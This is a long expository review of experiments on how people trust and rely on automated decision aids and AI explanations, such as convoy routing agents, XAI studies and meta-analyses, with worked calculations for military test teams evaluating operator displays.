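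In April 2022 Porter and Fealing recommended TOAST for anyone using any system, including to predict misuse and disuse. Their experiment, published that July, gives less reason for confidence in it. They analysed data from 294 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants sorted pictures of full cartridges, which had to go to soldiers, and empty casings, which had to go to a warehouse. They could sort the objects themselves or leave the job to a simulated assistant called Helper, which was right 90 per cent of the time for about half the participants and 60 per cent for the others.

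In the first phase, participants chose case by case whether to overrule Helper. In the second, they chose for four objects at a time, and the penalty for each error varied between 1 and 100 points. They filled in the questionnaire before, between and after the two phases.

After the first phase, trust had fallen significantly among people with the poor version of Helper and had hardly changed among those with the good one, so the scores did respond to capability. But after the second phase, trust fell in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before. Perhaps people disliked losing control over single decisions, or the higher stakes made Helper's errors more memorable. A test team that saw such a drop couldn't conclude that the machine had become worse.

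The share of people who sorted by hand ranged from 56 to 69 per cent and tended to increase with the penalty. Porter and Fealing report that trust scores at the end did not correlate with reliance (r = −0.03). However, they measured reliance as a slope describing how choices changed with the penalty, so someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero. The experiment therefore shows that TOAST did not predict how people reacted to higher stakes, but it does not show whether TOAST predicts how often they use a machine.

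Older questionnaires also have problems. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, investigated whether a popular survey biases people's answers. They also note that researchers routinely use trust as a design goal even though it may not predict reliance well. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) states that the widely used Trust in Automation Scale had never been comprehensively validated, and sets out to validate it for AI. Questionnaires are inexpensive and can help explain crews' behavior, but they should not replace a record of the crews' decisions.

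### Counting what operators accept

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, classifies decisions by whether the machine was right and what the operator did.

| Machine's advice | Operator's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it or changes it for the worse | Disuse |
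| Wrong | Overrides it and corrects the error | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it but makes another error | Error |

If there are only two options, the last row can't occur, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Suppose an operator makes 100 such decisions and the machine's advice is right on 80 of them. If she accepts a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice, the number of correct decisions is

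80a + 20(1 − b)

| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 70% | 70% | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| With an explanation | 85% | 85% | 68 + 3 = 71 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80 + 0 = 80 |
| Distinguishes good advice from bad | 90% | 40% | 72 + 12 = 84 |

With the explanation, the operator makes nine more correct decisions, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. She accepts more of both, which raises her total because most of the advice is good. She would make even more correct decisions without the explanation if she simply accepted every recommendation. A test team that looked only at the total would miss this and call the explanation a success.

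Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues apply to these decisions, separates the two effects. It measures a person's ability to discriminate by

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the first two rows a equals b, so d′ is 0. In the last row it is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53.

The formula for correct decisions also shows that an operator beats blind acceptance only if 20(1 − b) is greater than 80(1 − a), which means that she must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right advice. With a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, the factor is 19. This assumes that all errors are equally serious. If the wrong route leads into an ambush and an unnecessary detour adds ten minutes, an operator who rejects a lot of good advice may still do better than blind acceptance.

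Testers also need many wrong recommendations to measure how often people accept them. With 20 wrong recommendations and a true acceptance rate of 70 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 323 wrong recommendations, even if the decisions are independent. To collect that many, testers need about 1,600 decisions with a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, and about 32,000 with one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

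Testers can plant errors in the machine's recommendations, but this changes the behavior they are trying to measure. An operator who sees an error in one of every five recommendations will probably watch more closely than one who sees an error in one of every hundred. A test with many planted errors may therefore underestimate how much operators over-rely on the machine in service.

### Three levels of information

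Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to guide the design of displays. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around her, what it means and what will happen next. The model applies the same division to information about the machine. This is how it might look for the convoy:

| Level | Information about the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
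| 1 | Its state, goals and proposed actions | The convoy should leave the main road at the bridge |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Someone has reported a roadblock ahead, and the trucks can't cross the northern ford |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | Arrival 12 minutes late, with an 85 per cent chance of avoiding a halt |

Operators may not need every level. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough for an informed decision, so a display can leave out the reasoning. More information also means more to read, which adds to the operator's workload. The display can offset some of this by calculating the chances of success so that the operator doesn't have to, or by using graphics. For example, the size and opacity of a vehicle's icon could represent its capabilities and how soon it will reach a target.

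Chen and colleagues argue that trust should go down when a machine is unreliable and its display makes this clear, so they do not expect trust to increase with transparency. They predict much lower rates of misuse, disuse and error. Their report presents a framework and example displays, but no experiment that tests this prediction.

The model covers what to show, on the assumption that the information is true. If the routing software relies on a written list of threats and vehicle limits, the second level can report which items the software used. If a neural network chose the route, another program may have to infer the reasons, and these may not match how the network made its choice. A display that cited a roadblock the network had ignored would mislead the operator about when to accept the network's advice again. The third level is easier to verify because testers can compare the predicted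 chances of success with the results, as they do with a detector's confidence scores.

### Experiments with convoys and uncrewed vehicles

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) contains the clearest warning against simply showing operators more of the machine's reasoning. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, which participants could accept or reject. They also had to look for targets in the vehicles' camera feeds and read messages from a commander, so they could not give RoboLeader their full attention.

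Wright and colleagues studied complacency, which in this task meant accepting incorrect suggestions from RoboLeader. They assigned each participant to one level of transparency and recorded how often participants accepted incorrect suggestions, how often they rejected correct ones, and how long they took to decide. They also measured workload with a questionnaire and eye tracking.

In the first experiment, a map showed possible events along the current route but nothing about the alternative. Giving participants access to RoboLeader's reasoning reduced complacency. When added information created ambiguity, it encouraged complacency again, and participants' performance and trust calibration worsened.

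In the second experiment, the map showed possible events on both routes. Access to the machine's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, with worse performance and shorter decision times.

A likely explanation is that reasoning helps most when operators have no other way to check the advice. Participants could learn about the alternative route only through RoboLeader in the first experiment, but could look at the map in the second. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from badly chosen explanations. This seems plausible, though it rests on a comparison between two separate experiments.

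Here people decided faster but did worse, perhaps because they had stopped examining the advice. This is a caution for test teams, who usually count a faster response as an improvement.

An operator who accepts wrong advice may still be paying attention. If she knows nothing about the alternative route, she has little basis for overruling an agent that is usually right, and accepting everything may be her best policy. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that earlier RoboLeader studies couldn't distinguish complacent operators from those who realised they knew too little to intervene. Testers could separate the two by asking operators, after some decisions, what they knew about each route. An operator who missed a relevant fact on her screen was probably complacent. If the fact wasn't available to her, the designers should change the display.

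*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) describes a task that avoids part of this problem. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles, and for every mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a second one, so they always had a worked-out alternative to compare, as in the 100-decision example. Each participant used all three levels of transparency, so differences between people affected the comparison less than in the convoy experiments, where each person saw only one level.

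Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, summarise this kind of research much more favourably. Across the studies they cover, operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent, and also considered transparent agents more trustworthy. Wright co-authored this summary too, but "consistently" is hard to reconcile with the convoy results from the same year. Higher perceived trustworthiness is also a poor measure of success by the 2014 report's standard that trust should match reliability. And if the agents were mostly right, operators could have performed better partly because they accepted more advice, whether right or wrong. The acceptance rates for right and wrong advice would show whether this happened, and anyone who cites an overall gain from transparency should report them alongside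 it.

### From simulators to trained crews

The 294 people in the sorting experiment earned between one and two dollars each and lost only points for errors. They were also free to quit. Another 120 people did so, and 63 per cent of them were in the groups that had to read how Helper worked. Soldiers can't drop out of training because an explanation is tedious, but they may skim it.

Training could change the results in either direction. Wright and colleagues list inexperience, high workload and consistently reliable machines as causes of overtrust. A trained crew has more experience, which should help, but it may also have worked with the machine for months without seeing it fail, which would make overtrust more likely. An hour-long experiment can't reproduce those months of use. Two of Lee and See's examples, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* and the pilots of an Airbus A320, were professionals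 who trusted automation too much. The pilots failed to take control as the autopilot crashed the aircraft.

Expertise also affects how people read displays. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with interpreting symbols did this far more efficiently than newcomers, and chess experts relied on patterns they had already learned. A display that overloads a novice may suit a trained operator, so workload results are particularly likely to change with the participants. Differences between participants also mattered in the second convoy experiment, where they had more influence than access to the agent's reasoning. Armed forces select their operators, who may therefore differ from the average participant.

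Some researchers do test professionals. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. These participants are much closer to the intended users, but interpreting a display in an experiment is easier than deciding during a night watch whether to overrule the system.

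Simulator studies are therefore best used to find faults in a display before a crew depends on it. If ambiguous details make people careless in a simulator, testers have good reason to check for the same effect in trained crews. To measure the size of the effect and how often a crew will accept wrong advice, testers need to study people like the machine's eventual users, under the workload those users will have.

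### What the Pentagon asks testers to examine

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets out policy and procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental testing, which comes earlier, the department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust, human-systems integration and human-machine teaming among the areas that need testing. It describes this testing as critical to avoiding costly rework, because developers refine a system alongside the plans for using it. A display that misleads operators is much cheaper to fix before those plans depend on it.

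In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter and colleagues had already asked testers to evaluate whether people and machines interact smoothly and with few errors. They included even fully autonomous systems, because someone still gives the initial orders. Where people and machines work as a team, they recommended starting with methods that behavioural scientists and sports statisticians use to evaluate human teams.

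A test of the convoy display could quantify these requests. The team would randomly assign trained crews to a display with or without the reasoning, and give both groups the same recommendations, including some wrong ones. It would report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong advice, along with workload and decision times. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar combination of measures (response time, workload and trust calibration) in a simulated base-defence task. Questionnaires before and after the test would show whether the crews' opinions had changed along with their behaviour.

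Trust can also change after the machine enters service. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that testing should involve users throughout a system's life, and that traditional methods need adapting for deployed systems that require continued monitoring. A recorder on the convoy could log every recommendation and response, but the log would not always show which recommendations were right. Service records can reveal many cases of over-reliance, because the convoy runs into trouble on the route it accepted, but they miss most cases of under-reliance, because nobody may ever learn whether a rejected route was safe. To measure under-reliance, testers would have to bring the crews back from time to time to a simulator, where the testers know which routes are safe.

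## Experiments on whether explanations correct over-reliance and under-reliance

DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). According to the call for proposals, quoted in Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself*, AI's success was part of the problem, because the newer and more effective systems were also harder to explain.

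The programme was meant to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025). By that standard, an explanation fails if it makes people trust a poor system more. Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), list what a user would want to know: why the machine did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors.

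DARPA divided the work into building more explainable models, designing interfaces to present explanations, and studying the psychology of explanation. Its developer teams worked on the models and interfaces (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sets out the chain of effects that the programme assumed for evaluation. Explanations should improve performance and the user's mental model, meaning her understanding of how the machine works and when it fails. Both improvements should then lead to appropriate trust. Evaluators were to measure the performance of the AI alone and of the human and AI together, because an explainable drone might work more slowly than an ordinary one but still be more likely to succeed.

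*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a StarCraft II experiment that tested most of this chain. Participants first did a task alone, then with AI helpers, and then with the same kind of help after seeing explanations. The explanations improved both the participants' mental models and their joint performance with the AI. Participants could better tell when the AI would do well or badly, and they used this knowledge in the game. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations, which makes it less likely that practice alone produced the gain.

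Trust by itself is weaker evidence. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) showed people how well a game-playing agent was likely to perform in the current situation and in similar ones, with a short written explanation. These users trusted and accepted the agent significantly more than users who saw no explanation. To judge whether that was an improvement, a tester would need to know whether trust also fell in the situations the agent handled badly.

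### Why many earlier results looked favourable

By 2020 several experiments seemed to show that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of them and noticed that the AI alone would have done better still. Three of the eight measured accuracy as follows.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
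|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |

In tasks like these, as in the 100-decision example, people score higher just by accepting more advice. A fair test needs an AI about as accurate as the people it advises, so that accepting its advice blindly helps little.

### Confidence scores compared with explanations

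The income figures in the table come from an experiment that separated general trust in a model from trust in its particular answers. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants answered each of 40 questions on their own, then saw information from a model and chose whether to submit its answer or theirs. They gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

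Some participants saw a score showing how often the model was right about similar people, for instance 9 times out of 10. They adopted its answer much more often than other participants when the score was above 80 per cent, and about as often when it was lower. Without the scores, people relied on the model about equally in easy and hard cases.

The confidence scores therefore improved calibration, but the final answers were no more accurate. Part of the reason is arithmetical. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 100 hard cases, and the model is right in 22 of these and the person in 18. The model is then four percentage points more accurate across the 100 cases, and a person with no other clue should side with it in every disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the model was more accurate than the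 participants at every level of confidence. Even when a low score made participants doubt the model's answer, their own answer was less likely to be right.

Nine further participants saw explanations instead of confidence scores. Bars based on Shapley values showed how far each fact had pushed the model towards predicting a high or low income. Participants adopted the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence, much like people who saw only the answer. The researchers had hoped that in uncertain cases no bar would stand out and people would take this as a warning. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect, although groups of the same size were enough to reveal the effect of confidence scores.

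### Explanations of wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,626 people, about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, at 84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions.

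On average, every group that had the AI's help outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people. On beer reviews, people alone reached 82 per cent accuracy, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted words that had influenced the answer, reached 88. Explanations did not significantly improve performance over confidence scores on any of the three tasks.

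The averages combine two opposite effects on beer reviews and logic questions, where explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better when the AI made mistakes. People working alone would easily have avoided most of those mistakes, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less.

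Better explanations did not solve the problem. On the review tasks, explanations a researcher picked by hand did no better than automatic ones. The team also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but doubting an answer helps only if they can find the right one, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

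The logic questions show most clearly why a good argument can mislead. The researchers took explanations of the correct options from a preparation book and wrote an argument in the same style for each wrong option. Participants therefore read a reasonable-sounding argument even when the AI recommended a wrong option.

How much such an argument should change a reader's mind depends on how often a wrong answer would come with an equally convincing one. Suppose an AI is right 65 per cent of the time. If its arguments for right answers convince the reader 90 per cent of the time and its arguments for wrong answers 30 per cent, a convincing argument triples the odds that the answer is right, from 65 to 35 to 195 to 35, which is a probability of about 85 per cent. If both kinds convince her 90 per cent of the time, the probability stays at 65 per cent. Language models can write a fluent case for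 almost any answer, so their explanations tend towards the second case unless the reader can check the claims in them.

People's opinions were again a poor guide. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with hand-picked explanations that adapted to its confidence, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. Experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations make people surer of their own decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that AI help raised confidence slightly, with no evidence that an explanation raised it further.

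*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence rose but accuracy did not. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8 per cent after seeing the answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. If the AI was that accurate on these questions, participants would have scored far higher by accepting all its answers, so their main error was under-reliance, and the explanations didn't correct it. Each extra point of initial confidence in their own answer cut the odds that participants would adopt a conflicting one by 42 per cent, which would reduce a 50 per cent chance to about 37 per cent. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so these figures are rough.

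### A transparent model and the mistakes people missed

An explanation may mislead because it is unfaithful to the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) removed this possibility by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw its terms, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features or eight, but the predictions were the same across displays in nearly every case.

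People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate, which was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, both in the original experiment and in a repeat with prices scaled down to the national level. The formula with eight visible features did worst on several other measures. These results cast some doubt on the view that an operator with a faithful and simple account of the machine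 will catch its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the visible formula distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before learning there would be a model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and the visible formula no longer made a significant difference for them, though it still did harm among participants who didn't see the message.

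The message gave people information about the case in front of them, not about how the model worked, and they could infer from it that the model might be wrong.

### Making people think before they accept

Interfaces can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people engage with the advice, for example by delaying the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations.

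Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that forcing also made people rely less on correct advice in that experiment. Suppose an operator accepts 90 of every 100 correct recommendations and 70 of every 100 wrong ones. If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, then in 100 decisions she correctly accepts 72 recommendations and correctly rejects 6, for a total of 78 correct decisions. If forcing lowers her acceptance rates to 85 and 50 per cent, she correctly accepts 68 and correctly rejects 10, which is still 78. She rejects four more wrong recommendations but also four more correct ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more serious than rejecting a correct one.

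Buçinca and colleagues also found a trade-off between how well people performed with an interface and how much they trusted and liked it. A test team that chose a display by operator preference could therefore pick one that operators perform worse with. The benefit went disproportionately to people with a high need for cognition, a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

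Having people answer first does not by itself correct their reliance on a model. In the income experiment, everyone answered before seeing the model's answer, and the Shapley bars still had no visible effect on their reliance.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of avoiding its errors, and an explanation helps if it makes checking cheap enough. The idea can be written as a simple inequality. If advice is wrong with probability q, a wrong decision costs L and a check that reliably reveals the right answer costs c, then checking pays when

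qL > c

Suppose the routing software is wrong one time in five and a wrong route delays the convoy by an hour. Checking the advice then avoids an average delay of 12 minutes. If comparing the routes by hand takes 20 minutes, the operator saves time by accepting the advice, but if the software names a roadblock that she can confirm by radio in 5 minutes, it is faster on average to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied these quantities in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. The results were consistent with the idea.

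| What the researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes, but reduced it on harder ones |
| Effort of understanding the explanation | The easier it was, the more over-reliance fell |
| Payment for a correct answer | Higher pay reduced over-reliance |

In the last experiment, participants also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand, and on explanations of hard mazes.

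Mazes suit this approach unusually well because they take time to solve, but anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it crosses a wall. In many other tasks, checking an answer is not much easier than finding one. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that judging a written explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as answering the question, which may be why explanations so often failed to help.

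This account fits several of the other results. The Shapley bars showed participants how the model had reached its answer, but nobody can use them to confirm that a particular person earned more than $50,000. An explanation can therefore describe the model accurately and still be useless for checking its advice. The account also fits the convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues, where the agent's reasoning helped mainly when the map gave operators no information about the alternative route.

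The apartment results fit this account less well. Participants could see the price per bathroom and the number of bathrooms, so a check would have taken seconds, but they still missed the error. Easy checks seem to help people who have some reason to make them. The failure could also be attributed to the effort of noticing the problem, but an account that blames hidden effort for every failure can explain any result.

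In StarCraft II, people learned in advance what the AI was good at and could divide the work accordingly, so checking single answers doesn't explain the gain there either. This kind of explanation may be more useful to an operator who has no time to check anything once the mission starts.

If a hazard detector reports a pedestrian and marks the location, the operator can check that spot and dismiss a false alarm within a second. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it marks nothing, and she would have to search the whole image to find the error. Marked regions may therefore correct over-reliance on the detector's alarms but not over-reliance on the absence of an alarm, which is usually more dangerous.

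### What the pooled results say about explanations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

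| Experiments | Results | Human with AI, compared with human alone | Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| With an explanation | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |
| AI better than human | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human better than AI | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

People did better with an AI than without one, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. The relative ability of human and AI mattered far more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people alone classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, an AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the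 two together only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

They suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide the work. The average result supports this for the kinds of explanation that researchers had usually tested. It tells us less about explanations designed to make advice easy to check, because the analysis recorded only whether an experiment included an explanation. The analysis also compares different experiments, which varied in many other ways, and average performance can stay the same even when people accept more right advice and more wrong advice.

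In contrast, a later analysis by the same team seems to favour explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than alone (+0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). The improvement over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it did not (p = 0.002).

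On that comparison, explanations can look useful merely because they make people accept more advice. The overall improvement was larger where the AI was better than the people, so greater acceptance alone could have produced the result. *AutoAnalysis* reports no corresponding benefit of explanations against the better of human and AI alone, a comparison possible for only 171 of the results. The researchers call their analysis of such factors exploratory and did not correct it for the number of factors they tried. They also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work. The finding justifies controlled experiments with language-model explanations, but designing a cockpit display around it would be premature.

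### From online workers to operators

Nearly all the participants in the main experiments were online workers earning a few dollars, and their tasks did not change while they were deciding. They took about 17 seconds on a beer review and about a minute on a logic question. Zhang and colleagues made participants wait ten seconds before submitting an answer, to encourage them to pay attention. An operator supervising a convoy may have less time than that, with radio messages coming in.

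The inequality for checking suggests that her situation would change the results in opposing ways. Time pressure makes the minutes spent on each check matter more. Higher stakes make checking more valuable, and better pay did reduce over-reliance in the mazes. But a machine in service should also fail much less often than the AIs in these experiments, which were wrong on roughly a sixth to a third of the items. If the routing software failed once in a hundred recommendations, a 5-minute check would save time on average only if a wrong route delayed the convoy by more than 500 minutes. Operators who stop checking very reliable software may be choosing sensibly on average, but may still miss an error with serious consequences.

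Participants in the review and income experiments also received much more feedback than operators in service would. They learned after every decision whether they and the AI had been right, which gave them an excellent opportunity to discover when the AI was unreliable, but they still over-relied on it on some tasks.

The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between experts and other participants, or between online workers and others. In *AutoAnalysis*, online workers benefited less from AI than other people. Neither result concerns trained crews using equipment they know well.

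For a team designing an operator's display, the warning about unusual apartments is probably the idea most worth trying. It is short and directs attention to the scene instead of the software. Developers who follow EASA's guidance already have to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within specified limits, so much of the necessary information would be available. But the experiment showed warnings for only two of the eight apartments, and they were always justified. A monitor on a vehicle will raise false alarms, and a crew that has dismissed many of them may dismiss the next warning even if it is justified. Testers would have to measure how reliance changes as false alarms accumulate, which takes longer than the 15 minutes most participants spent on the task.
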